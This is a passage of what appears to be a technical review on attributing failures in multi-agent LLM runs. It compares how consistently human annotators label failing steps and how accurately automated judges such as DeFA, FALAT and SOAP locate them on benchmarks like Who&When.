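Similar totals can still be wrong. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) warn that most estimates of preventable deaths rely on one to three reviewers per case, and that ignoring the reviewers' errors can distort the results. The distortion is easiest to see when the event is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and a reviewer recognises 24 of them but also wrongly marks 5 percent of the other 970. The reviewer then reports about 73 preventable deaths, more than twice the true number, and only about a third of those labels are right. Reviewers can overcount a rare category of agent failure in the same way.

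### Knowing how the case ended

A bad outcome also changes how reviewers judge the care that came before it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney tested this in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), using 21 cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only the outcome, so that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. They divided the 42 versions into two sets and gave them to 112 anaesthesiologists who did not know the purpose of the study.

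The two versions in each pair described the same care and differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Hindsight also affects what kind of error reviewers find. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight ambiguous cases and identify cognitive biases, such as premature closure, in the reasoning of the doctors described. The physicians belonged to a society devoted to improving diagnosis, but they could not agree on which biases were present. They reported twice as many biases when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis. This casts some doubt on the rate of premature closure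 that Graber and colleagues reported, because their reviewers knew every diagnosis had gone wrong.

Giving reviewers more evidence may not help. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, which also found these effects in judgements of acute care, suggests that a fuller record can strengthen hindsight bias. A clinician who knows the outcome can search the record for early signs of it, including signs that meant little at the time. A reviewer who knows that an agent's run failed can do the same with its trace, which is a very full record.

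Reviewers need some knowledge of the outcome of an agent's run. In the film run from Who&When, a reviewer who knows that the correct answer is six knows to recount the films. But knowing the outcome becomes a problem when the reviewer judges a search that was reasonable at the time but happened to lead nowhere. Researchers could measure how much the outcome affects reviewers' judgments as Caplan and colleagues did, by showing two groups the same trace up to a certain step, then showing one group a successful ending and the other a failed one.

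### How experts labelled Who&When

Zhang and colleagues labelled Who&When in three rounds. They first divided the 184 logs equally among three experts, who labelled their share and marked any label that seemed uncertain. In the second round, the experts discussed the uncertain labels until they all agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. In the last round, each expert checked another's labels, and the group reopened any that looked inconsistent. The work took 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

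The experts were uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their labels, and they still disagreed on some when they voted on one another's uncertain cases. Zhang and colleagues report no kappa, and their procedure could not have produced one for the whole collection because no two experts labelled the confident cases independently. In the last round, the checker already knew the first expert's answer and may have accepted a plausible label that the checker would not have chosen.

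The guidelines also required annotators to choose one agent for every run, even when they saw no obvious mistake. The published labels don't distinguish those runs from the others.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the logs record what each agent wrote but leave out much of what it received, such as its exact instructions and the part of the conversation it could see. If an agent fails to use a fact, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether it reasoned badly or never received the fact. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the 184 failures using these logs. The experts may have agreed on labels for those runs, but the logs could not show whether the labels were right.

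### Two collections that report agreement

Chen and colleagues built a collection, TraceElephant, which includes the agents' inputs. It has 220 failed runs by CaptainAgent teams, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-agent. Three annotators with at least a year's experience of building and debugging agent systems labelled the runs, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. Before the discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step.

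These figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. Chen and colleagues write that they distributed the traces evenly among the annotators, but alpha requires at least two labels for the same trace, so it is unclear how many traces the figures cover. They also don't specify how alpha treats the distance between two steps. If near misses count only slightly as disagreement, alpha could be 0.64 even if annotators often disagreed about the exact step.

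TraceElephant also uses a different rule from Who&When. Its annotators looked for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, and treated a mistake as recoverable while another agent still had the job of catching it. If a checking agent had approved the wrong answer in the film run, TraceElephant's annotators would blame the checker, while reviewers using Who&When's rule would choose the earliest decisive error, the misreading at step 16. The two groups could therefore disagree on every such run even if the reviewers within each group always agreed.

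*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger labelling effort, covering 400 failed runs from τ²-Bench, in which agents serve airline and shop customers, and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair software. The runs average 29 steps in τ²-Bench and 120 in SWE-Bench Pro. Three people from a pool of 20 labelled each run with the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, and the final label needed at least two votes. The annotators agreed very well on the step in τ²-Bench (kappa 0.91) and less well in SWE-Bench Pro (kappa 0.67).

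The SWE-Bench Pro figure leaves out the hardest runs. Qi and colleagues started with 110 runs and removed the 24 in which all three annotators chose different steps. In the remaining 86, any two annotators agreed on average 66.7 percent of the time. Since at least two of the three agreed in each of these runs, all three must have agreed in about 43, or half. Counting the 24 removed runs as complete disagreement lowers pairwise agreement to 52 percent and agreement among all three to about 39 percent. Removing the disputed runs makes sense for a test with one right answer, but a developer can't discard a failure just because its cause is hard to find.

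The annotators also had help that may have raised their agreement. Before they began, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each proposed a failing step, using the details of the failed tests or unmet requirements, and the annotators saw all three proposals. To check for undue influence, Qi and colleagues compared each model's proposals with the final labels:

| Model | Match on τ²-Bench (%) | Match on SWE-Bench Pro (%) |
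|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2 | 55.8 |

The annotators clearly didn't follow a single model, but they could have chosen among the same three proposals most of the time. That would make agreement much more likely than if each had searched the whole trace alone. Qi and colleagues don't report the share of final labels that match at least one proposal, which would be more informative.

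### Agreement on the step and on the kind of error

Qi and colleagues also asked annotators to give each critical error two labels. The first is its phase (planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification), which is close to the four stages. The second is the source the error contradicted, such as the task instructions or something earlier in the run. In a separate pilot, three computer science students examined every step of 50 failed runs from Who&When and AgentDebugBench, a similar collection. They marked all the errors they found, then recorded what happened to each error that wasn't the critical one.

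| Study | What reviewers decided | Agreement (kappa or alpha) | Pairs that agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Responsible agent | 0.72 | – |
| | Failing step | 0.64 | – |
| Qi and colleagues, τ²-Bench | Failing step | 0.91 | 91.2 |
| | Phase | 0.73 | 84.0 |
| | Contradicted source | 0.41 | 68.9 |
| Qi and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | Failing step | 0.67 | 66.7 |
| | Phase | 0.42 | 61.8 |
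| | Contradicted source | 0.38 | 52.4 |
| Qi and colleagues, pilot | Whether a step is an error | 0.54 | – |
| | What became of the error | 0.38 | – |

In both τ²-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, annotators agreed more on where the error was than on what kind of error it was. Part of the gap in kappa comes from the correction for chance. Two people rarely choose the same step out of 29 by luck, whereas they will often choose the same source when two labels cover nearly all cases. But the uncorrected percentages show the same order. (The kappa of 0.38 for the contradicted source on SWE-Bench Pro is probably too high. A single label covers about three-quarters of the settled cases, so chance would explain most of an agreement of 52 percent.)

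A τ²-Bench run shows how two reviewers can agree on which step failed but disagree on the type of error. A customer asked whether the agent could upgrade only the outbound flight to business class. At step 25 the agent offered to do so, although its instructions said that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. The later payment attempts failed, and the agent handed the customer to a human. The annotators chose step 25 as the critical error. TrajDebug, the diagnostic program that Qi and colleagues built, classifies it as a planning error because the agent committed to an impossible plan. A reviewer could equally call it a reasoning error, since the rule was in the agent's input and the agent failed to apply it.

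Developers can therefore rely less on counts of failures by stage than on the positions of the failing steps. The medical figures are consistent with this. Schiff and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.58 for the failed diagnostic step, about midway between the two phase figures in the table.

The judgements were hard in the pilot. The three students all accepted 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, and only one error per run was critical. Agents later repaired 205 of the other 331, while 104 persisted to the end and 22 had no effect on later steps. A reviewer looking for the critical error has to separate these groups, but the students' kappa for this decision was only 0.38. Other annotators then reached a surprisingly high 0.91 on the critical step itself. The τ²-Bench runs may be clearer, but those annotators also had the failure details and three suggested answers.

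### MP-Bench and the case for several answers

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption behind majority votes and consensus discussions that each failed run has one right answer. They argue that reviewers compare a run with the course of action they would have expected, and that experts can reasonably expect different things. If one analyst thinks an agent should search the web first and another accepts starting with code, they will blame different steps.

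MP-Bench is a collection of 289 runs on tasks from GAIA and AssistantBench. Magentic-One produced 169 of them, averaging 33 steps, and CaptainAgent teams produced 120, averaging 8. Three freelance experts, who had passed an interview and a trial, each read every run. For every step, they recorded whether it was a failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead. This took about 346 hours in total, or 72 minutes per run. MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts flagged them, rather than resolving the experts' disagreements.

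All three experts flagged 16.2 percent of the steps that anyone flagged, exactly two flagged 27.8 percent, and only one flagged 56.1 percent. These shares imply that when one expert flagged a step, any given colleague also flagged it just under half the time.

The figures leave out the steps that nobody flagged, which makes agreement look worse than it was. Suppose the three experts flag six steps between them in a run of 33, in the proportions above. Any two experts would agree on about 90 percent of the 33 steps, and kappa would be about 0.42. That is close to the doctors' agreement on adverse events in Utah and Colorado.

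A more serious problem is that the experts were not asked which mistake had caused the run to fail. The written instructions told them to mark each action as correct or incorrect and to flag every occurrence of a repeated failure. The instructions also allowed for runs with a correct final answer, in which no flagged step could have caused a failure. In the film run with the invented detour, an expert following these instructions could flag the wrong page at step 4, the misreading at step 16 and the wrong answer at step 19. If a colleague considered step 4 harmless exploration, the two would disagree about that step even if both thought step 16 had caused the failure.

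When only one expert flags a step, that expert may have noticed something the others missed or may simply be wrong. Showing the flag and its explanation to the other two experts would help to tell these cases apart, as would correcting the step and rerunning the agents, but the study does neither.

The better evidence that a failure can have several valid answers comes from the 24 SWE-Bench Pro runs that Qi and colleagues removed. In each, three annotators with the same information and rules had to name one responsible step, and they named three different ones. Such disagreement can also be expected in some runs because a failure can have two independent causes and different definitions can select different steps. But on τ²-Bench, pairs of annotators chose the same step 91 percent of the time. Some failures therefore have several defensible answers, though the 56.1 percent in MP-Bench doesn't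 measure how many.

### Whether single labels make models look weak

The MP-Bench study also claims that language models are good at failure attribution and seem weak only because tests like Who&When accept a single answer. To support this, the researchers asked each model three times to list all the mistakes in a run, and ranked the steps by how often the model named them. They scored how closely this ranking matched the experts' ranking using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG).

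The score rewards a model for placing widely flagged steps near the top. Each step in the model's ranking earns a gain gᵢ that depends on how many experts flagged it, and steps further down count for less:

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), where i is the position in the ranking.

Dividing a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible ranking gives a score from 0 to 1. Suppose all three experts flagged step 16 of the film run, one flagged step 4, and one flagged step 19. A model ranks step 4 first and step 16 second, and misses step 19. If each step's gain is the number of experts who flagged it, the model's DCG is 1/1 + 3/1.585 = 2.89. The best ranking has a DCG of 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.13, so the model scores 0.70. Step accuracy would give it zero, because its first choice is wrong.

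MP-Bench's main results use only the top five positions and a version of the gain that gives extra weight to steps flagged by several experts:

| Model | Magentic-One runs | CaptainAgent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

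All the models beat a random ranking, so they find many of the steps that experts object to. This doesn't show that single labels caused the poor results on Who&When, because the runs, the question and the score are different, most of the models are newer, and each model had three attempts. A fair test would score the same model answers both ways. It would also score each human expert against the other two, because without a human result nobody can tell whether 0.44 is good.

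The labels from Qi and colleagues suggest that ambiguity only partly explains low scores. On τ²-Bench, where annotators rarely disagreed, the best of the three models still missed the final label in 23 percent of runs, even though it had the details of the failure. The missing inputs that Chen and colleagues describe may also lower scores on Who&When.

In and colleagues also treat variation between a model's repeated answers as a sign that it captures different perspectives, as a group of experts would. But answers can vary for many reasons, including guessing, so similar amounts of disagreement don't show that people and models disagree about the same things. The advice to avoid a sampling temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness, has weak support. Across all runs, GPT-5.1 scored 0.552 at both zero and one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.587 at zero and 0.592 at one. Only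 the small Qwen model did much worse at zero, scoring 0.389 instead of 0.455.

Combining different models has clearer benefits. Combinations of three models, with one attempt each, scored 0.48 to 0.50 on the Magentic-One runs, while the best single model scored 0.44 with three attempts. Different models also disagreed more than repeated attempts by the same model did, so each model probably found steps that the others missed.

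The models' explanations also scored well in the study, mostly between 7 and 8 out of 10. GPT-5.1 gave these scores after comparing each explanation with a summary it had written of the experts' reasons. Using other models to write the summaries and judge the explanations changed the scores but hardly changed the models' ranking. However, agreement among judge models doesn't establish that human experts would rate the explanations as highly.

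### What raises agreement and what consensus hides

Specific questions and written rules help most when they settle a recurring dispute in advance, as Wang and colleagues' decision tree and the revised MAST definitions did. Qi and colleagues required annotators to cite a concrete contradiction, and did not let their students add an error for a vague reason, such as the agent seeming "off-track". Such rules make labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

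Practice at reviewing may also improve agreement, but the evidence is mixed. In the New York study, agreement tended to rise with the physicians' experience of reviewing records, but such experience made no apparent difference in the 1988 study of anaesthetic mishaps.

Adding reviewers reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If one reviewer's rating has reliability r and the reviewers err independently, the average of k ratings has reliability

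R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.40, roughly the kappa for adverse events in Utah and Colorado, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.67 for the average of three reviewers' ratings and 0.77 for five. With r = 0.20, as for negligence, the reliability for three is 0.43. The formula doesn't account for errors that reviewers share. Anaesthesiologists in Caplan and colleagues' experiment judged the same care more harshly after a permanent injury, and averaging the ratings of a hundred of them would not remove that bias. Similarly, annotators who all read the same model's suggestions may all overlook the same step.

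The reported error rate also depends on how many experts must flag a step before it counts as an error. With the MP-Bench annotations, a rule that accepts any expert's flag would count about six times as many errors as a rule that requires all three, and a majority rule would keep 44 percent of the flagged steps.

A consensus label doesn't show how the reviewers reached it. In about half of the SWE-Bench Pro runs that Qi and colleagues kept, the final label differed from the step one of the three annotators chose. A judge model that chooses that annotator's step scores zero, the same as if it had chosen a wrong step at random. Discussion can hide even more, because a unanimous label doesn't show whether new evidence persuaded the doubtful reviewer or the others just argued longer, or whether a different group would have reached the same answer.

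Researchers can avoid much of this by publishing each reviewer's first label and confidence alongside the final label. Readers could then test a method separately on clear and disputed runs. A team that can't have three people read every run can still measure how often its reviewers agree on a sample. At the pace of the Who&When experts, a second independent reading of 50 runs would take about 23 hours.

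## Automated judges tested against human labels

Most teams have far more failed runs than they can read, so researchers have tried using a judge model, a language model that reads a trace and identifies the failing step. They usually report step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which the judge picks exactly the step that humans labelled. Many also report agent accuracy, the share in which it picks the labelled agent, which is easier because a run has fewer agents than steps.

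### Three ways to prompt a judge

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of showing a trace to GPT-4o. In whole-trace prompting, the judge gets the question and the full log, and names an agent and a step in one answer. In step-by-step prompting, it gets the log one step at a time and decides whether each step contains a mistake, stopping at the first "yes". In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then gets only that half and repeats the process until one step is left.

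Each scheme has a weakness. Whole-trace prompting makes the judge pick one message out of a long text. Step-by-step prompting returns the first step that looks wrong, before the judge has seen what happened next. In the film run with the invented detour, a judge that noticed the wrong page at step 4 would stop there and miss the misreading at step 16. Binary search can't recover from a wrong choice. A run of 128 steps takes seven choices, and a judge that gets each one right 80 percent of the time would get all seven right in about 21 percent of runs (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

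Zhang and colleagues ran each scheme with and without the correct answer to the question. The table gives step accuracy in percent:

| Scheme | CaptainAgent runs, with answer | CaptainAgent runs, without | Magentic-One runs, with answer | Magentic-One runs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

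The study's best result, 14.2 percent, is the unweighted average of the four step-by-step figures, so the 58 long Magentic-One runs count as much as the 126 short CaptainAgent runs. Across all 184 runs, the same results average about 16.5 percent.

Choosing a step at random would not do much worse than the automated judges. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) put the accuracy of random guessing at 12.1 percent on the short runs and 5.1 percent on the long ones. Zhang and colleagues give 19.1 percent for the short runs, which seems too high for runs that average 8.7 steps.

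Whole-trace prompting was much better at finding the responsible agent, with an accuracy of 51 to 55 percent. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a whole-trace judge choose the agent, then a step-by-step judge look for the mistake among that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on the long runs from 7.9 to 12.3 percent, but used about 149,000 tokens (word pieces), compared with 17,000 for whole-trace prompting alone. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also narrow the search to part of the log before choosing a step. They report gains in step accuracy of up to 24 percent over earlier methods.

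### Checking a trace against rules

AgentRx, the diagnostic program by Barke and colleagues, gives the judge a list of the rules the run broke, along with the trace. It first converts the log to a standard format. A language model then writes rules that a correct run should satisfy. It derives some once, from the tool descriptions and any written policy, and adds others at each step from the task and what has happened so far.

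Every rule has a guard, which determines when the rule applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. Ordinary code checks rules about numbers and formats, while a model checks those that need interpretation. AgentRx records each violation with its step number and the evidence. The judge then looks for the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure. It can disregard a violation that seems harmless in context, or answer that the trace is inconclusive.

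In one of Barke and colleagues' examples, a shop's agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a rule that this number must match the tool's response, counted the available options and recorded the mismatch. A similar rule in the film run could compare the Assistant's top ten at step 16 with the table from step 12. A rule that catches a sensible-looking plan for the wrong question would be harder to write.

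Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves step localization by a relative 75 percent on average over prior work. For the earlier version with 115 runs, Microsoft reported an absolute gain of 23.6 percentage points over simpler prompting. The advantage is smaller on Who&When, where Deng and colleagues tested AgentRx with three recent models and found a step accuracy of 36 to 40 percent. Binary search with the same models reached 32 to 38 percent. AgentRx looks for the critical failure step, which sometimes differs from the Who&When label, so some of its misses may be correct by its own definition. Its log is useful even when the judge is wrong, because a developer can check each recorded violation against the trace.

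### Following an error through the run

DeFA, the method by Deng and colleagues, works out how the steps depend on each other, because a list of suspicious steps doesn't show which one caused the others. Some dependencies follow from the form of the log, such as the one between a tool request and its result. A model writes the rules for matching these pairs, and an ordinary program applies them. Other dependencies come from content, as when a calculation uses a number from an earlier search.

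The model next marks the steps that may violate the task's requirements. It follows the links back to the sources of each suspicious step and forward to see whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected the error. In the film run, this connects the table at step 12 to the comparison at step 16 and the answer at step 19. In a final call, the model compares the candidates and judges whether a correct action was possible at each one and whether taking it would have made the run succeed. The model answers from the text alone, since DeFA doesn't rerun the agents. For long traces, DeFA shows the model one segment in full and summaries of the rest.

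With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the labelled step in 52.7 percent of all 184 Who&When runs. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but removed the information about how errors had spread between them, accuracy fell to 40.2 percent. The full version had the labelled step among its candidates in 83.2 percent of runs, but the final comparison chose the wrong step in more than a third of those runs.

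*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of how the run should have gone. The model writes it before seeing the intermediate steps, using the question, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final answer. The description comes first because a trace can be consistent with its own early mistake. If the orchestrator wrongly limits the film count to English-language films, every later step may look reasonable to a judge that has accepted the limit.

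FALAT then labels the links between suspicious steps. An "error shift" introduces a new error, a "follow-up" carries an existing one forward, a "correction" repairs one, and a "dead end" leads to output that goes unused. In the film run with the detour, the correction at step 6 would let FALAT discard step 4. FALAT keeps up to three candidates and chooses the earliest one that introduced an error, provided that fixing it should recover the right answer. It then compares its choice with the two steps on either side, to avoid settling too early on a plausible candidate.

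Removing the expectation lowered accuracy from 42.0 to 36.5 percent on the short runs but made practically no difference on the long runs (22.2 percent with it and 22.4 without). Splitting the trace into summaries at several levels of detail mattered more on both kinds of run.

### Scoring steps from a model's internal states

SOAP, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a model's hidden states instead of asking a model which step failed. Hidden states are the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. SOAP passes each step and its preceding context through a small open model, such as Qwen3.5-9B, and averages the hidden states over the step to get one vector v.

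SOAP also needs a collection of failed runs, but nobody has to label their steps. From the vectors of these runs it calculates a set of main directions (a singular value decomposition) and keeps a band of them. Most steps even in failed runs are ordinary, so these directions mainly reflect ordinary steps. A step that fits them poorly gets a high score:

S(t) = 1 / q(t),

where q(t) is the average squared projection of v onto the directions in the band.

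The highest score often goes to a later step that inherited the error. SOAP corrects for this with the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly one part of a text draws on another while the model processes it. The corrected score is

S′(i) = S(i) + γB(i),

where B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly they draw on step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the film run had only steps 12, 16 and 19, with scores of 1, 4 and 5, and γ is 0.6. Step 19 has no later steps and stays at 5. Step 16 rises to 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, and step 12 can reach at most 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. SOAP then chooses step 16 instead of the final answer.

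Without using the correct answers, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6 percent of the short runs and 34.5 percent of the long ones. The attention correction accounted for 8 percentage points of the result on short runs but only 1 point on long runs. SOAP processed a run in less than a second, while ErrorProbe, which makes several model calls, took about six seconds. SOAP produces only a score, so it doesn't explain to a developer what went wrong.

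SOAP isn't completely free of labels either, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used the labels of a fifth of the runs to choose the band, γ and other settings. Their control tests also suggest that some of the signal comes from superficial differences between labelled steps and other steps, which a method can benefit from without tracing any error. When they replaced the calculated directions with random ones, accuracy was still 33.3 percent on the short runs and 25.3 percent on the long ones. Choosing the longest step in each run found the labelled step in 19.5 percent of the long runs, compared with 4.6 percent for GPT-5 with whole-trace prompting and 18.4 percent with step-by-step prompting.

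*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents OAT, a method that learns only from successful runs. OAT predicts how the hidden states should develop and gives a high score to any step that departs from the prediction. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested it on Who&When, it found the labelled step in only 16.7 percent of the short runs and 10.1 percent of the long ones. This may be partly because OAT has a different target. Yeh and colleagues look for every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure, so OAT's highest-scoring step need not be the earliest error. They avoid the counterfactual definition because annotators have no perfect replacement action and cannot regenerate the rest of the run.

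*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, also from October 2026, tested whether models' hidden states contain information about the failing step that is missing from their answers. It trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to separate the labelled step from the others using the hidden states of seven small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). The probes found the labelled step in 37 to 48 percent of the short runs and 18 to 29 percent of the long ones. Prompting the same models found it in at most 24 percent of the short runs and 18 percent of the long ones.

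The study then tried to bring this information into the answer with a technique it calls grafting. It identified the attention heads (small components that direct a model's processing to earlier text) whose attention most often fell on the labelled step. During a test, grafting selects a step by a vote among these heads and pushes the model's output towards that step. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 14.3 to 30.2 percent on the short runs and from 7.1 to 10.7 percent on the long ones.

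The study concludes that the models' hidden states contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. The results show that a classifier can predict the label from hidden states, but the classifier learned from labelled runs, whereas the prompted models got no such training. It may have learned that failing steps tend to come early, or from a certain agent, or in long messages. A better comparison would train a second classifier on those features alone and measure how much the hidden states add.

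### Step accuracy on Who&When since 2025

Step accuracy has risen considerably since the first tests. The table shows the main results in percent:

| Method and model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.3–25.5 | 7.0–8.8 |
| Whole trace, Claude Sonnet 4 (as listed by Rafi and colleagues) | 38.8 | 18.9 |
| FALAT, best model for each kind of run | 46.0 | 29.1 |
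| ErrorProbe, GPT-5 (tested by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 49.2 | 16.1 |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 |
| Step by step, GPT-5.6 Luna (*ReCast*) | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Direct prompting, Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| Direct prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 52.7 over all runs | |

The figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra come from the mechanistic study, which needed some of the runs to train its probes. Every percentage it reports corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 63 short ones or 28 long ones. The test sets were therefore less than half of Who&When, and the results are much less precise than they look. The 95 percent intervals below (Wilson intervals) follow from those counts:

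| Model | Short runs correct, of 63 | Interval (%) | Long runs correct, of 28 | Interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 40–64 | 10 | 21–54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 | 39–63 | 10 | 21–54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 39–63 | 7 | 13–43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 | 34–58 | 11 | 24–58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 31–55 | 8 | 15–47 |

These counts aren't enough to rank the five models. On the long runs, the older Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by one run. But the improvement over GPT-4o is far too large to be chance, at least on the short runs. AI companies have released stronger models since, so a current judge may well do better.

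Much of the progress seems to come from the models themselves. Weighted to match the whole collection's mix of short and long runs, Terra's results would average about 47 percent with no special method. DeFA scored 52.7 percent, with an interval of roughly 46 to 60 percent, so its lead over a plainly prompted Terra is uncertain. DeFA clearly helps GLM-5.2, the model it uses, which scored only 27.2 percent with step-by-step prompting and 17.9 percent with the whole trace. Running DeFA with Opus 5 or Terra would show whether a structured method still adds much to a stronger model.

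DeFA's accuracy fell on longer runs, to 45.8 percent for runs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2 percent (about 5 correct answers in 29 runs) for runs of 33 to 130 steps. Developers need the most help with long runs, because they can read a ten-step log themselves in a few minutes.

Scores for the same method differ between papers, so comparing them needs care. Zhang and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting of GPT-4o without the correct answer scored 15.3 percent on the short runs and 8.8 percent on the long ones. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, who used half of the runs at a time, measured 20.6 and 13.8 percent. They warn against reading much into differences of two to five points on a single subset.

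*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the higher of the published score and its own reproduced score for any baseline method without complete public code. This avoids underrating those methods, but the published and reproduced scores may come from different conditions.

One such condition is access to the correct answer. *BLADE* (2026) withholds it from every method, which matches live use, where a developer investigating a failure doesn't have it. During development, the answer is often available. Supplying it usually helps, but SOAP's accuracy on the short runs fell from 47.6 to 43.4 percent when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues did so.

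### Near misses

Exact matching may seem too strict, because a developer who starts reading one step away from the error will usually find it. Across 184 runs with whole-trace prompting, GLM-5.2 named the labelled step in 17.9 percent and came within one step in 46.7 percent, so it missed by exactly one step in about 53 runs.

A judge that reads the whole log may produce so many near misses because it miscounts the messages, particularly if the log doesn't number them. It may also choose an orchestrator's faulty instruction when the label is on the next message, where another agent carries it out. Deng and colleagues converted all predictions to the benchmark's numbering, which would correct a constant offset but not a miscount. DeFA rarely missed by one step. Its accuracy was 52.7 percent for the exact step and 57.1 percent within one step.

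Most of DeFA's lead disappears when any answer within three steps of the human-labeled step counts as correct. By that measure, DeFA scored 71.7 percent with GLM-5.2, compared with 68.5 percent for whole-trace prompting. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole-trace prompting led by 72.8 to 69.0 percent.

These high numbers say little, because most Who&When runs are so short. In a nine-step run where every step is equally likely to carry the label, a random guess falls within one step 31 percent of the time and within three steps 63 percent of the time. For this reason, both Zhang and colleagues and Rafi and colleagues report margins only for the long runs:

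| Margin | Whole trace, GPT-4o (2025) | FALAT, GPT-5.4-Mini | FALAT, DeepSeek V3.2 | FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.4 | 22.2 | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| Within 1 step | 12.1 | 22.4 | 32.5 | 32.8 |
| Within 3 steps | 30.2 | 32.8 | 40.0 | 37.9 |
| Within 5 steps | 43.1 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 53.4 |

FALAT with GPT-5.4-Mini was five times as likely as the 2025 judge to identify the exact step, but no more likely to come within five steps of it. The newer methods have improved mainly at choosing the right step once they are in the right part of the run. They have improved less at finding that part, which a developer with a 100-step trace needs to do first.

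A ranked shortlist may be more useful than a range of neighbouring steps. SOAP's five highest-scoring steps included the labelled step in 50.6 percent of the long runs. FALAT's best result was similar, at 53.4 percent, but it allowed a margin of five steps on either side, which gives a developer up to 11 steps to read.

### What the judge can see

Chen and colleagues used TraceElephant, their collection with fuller traces, to measure how much a judge loses when it sees only what the agents wrote, as in Who&When. They removed information from the same traces and tested two kinds of judge. One read the whole trace at once, and the other was an agent that could search the trace and retrieve parts of it as needed. The table shows their step accuracy in percent:

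| Information available | Whole-trace judge | Searching judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 28 | 30 |
| Without the description of the task and system | 21 | 23 |
| Without the agents' inputs | 18 | 19 |
| Outputs only | 16 | 17 |

Recording the full trace therefore improved step accuracy by about three-quarters in relative terms, with the same judge. Agent accuracy improved less, from 51 to 62 percent for the whole-trace judge. In the film run, the inputs would show whether the Assistant received the complete table at step 12 or only an excerpt. If it received an excerpt, the fault would be in the handoff, not the Assistant's reasoning.

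The gain may be partly specific to TraceElephant. Its labelling rule assigns the failure to a later agent if that agent was supposed to catch the error, and a judge can hardly apply this rule without seeing each agent's instructions. The gain could be smaller for labels that mark the earliest decisive error.

Too much information can also hurt a judge's performance. On TraceElephant, step-by-step prompting reached 16.7 percent even with full traces and correct answers, while whole-trace prompting reached 28.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order. Chen and colleagues suggest that repeating the history at every step made the inputs too long for the model.

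The position of the error made a larger difference in the Magentic-One runs. The searching judge found 8 percent of the labelled steps in the first third of a run, 19 percent in the middle third and 52 percent in the last third. Late errors often leave direct evidence, such as a failed command, while a poor early plan may look reasonable until its consequences appear. Most of the labelled errors in these runs were early, where the judge found the smallest share.

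### What a match with the label means

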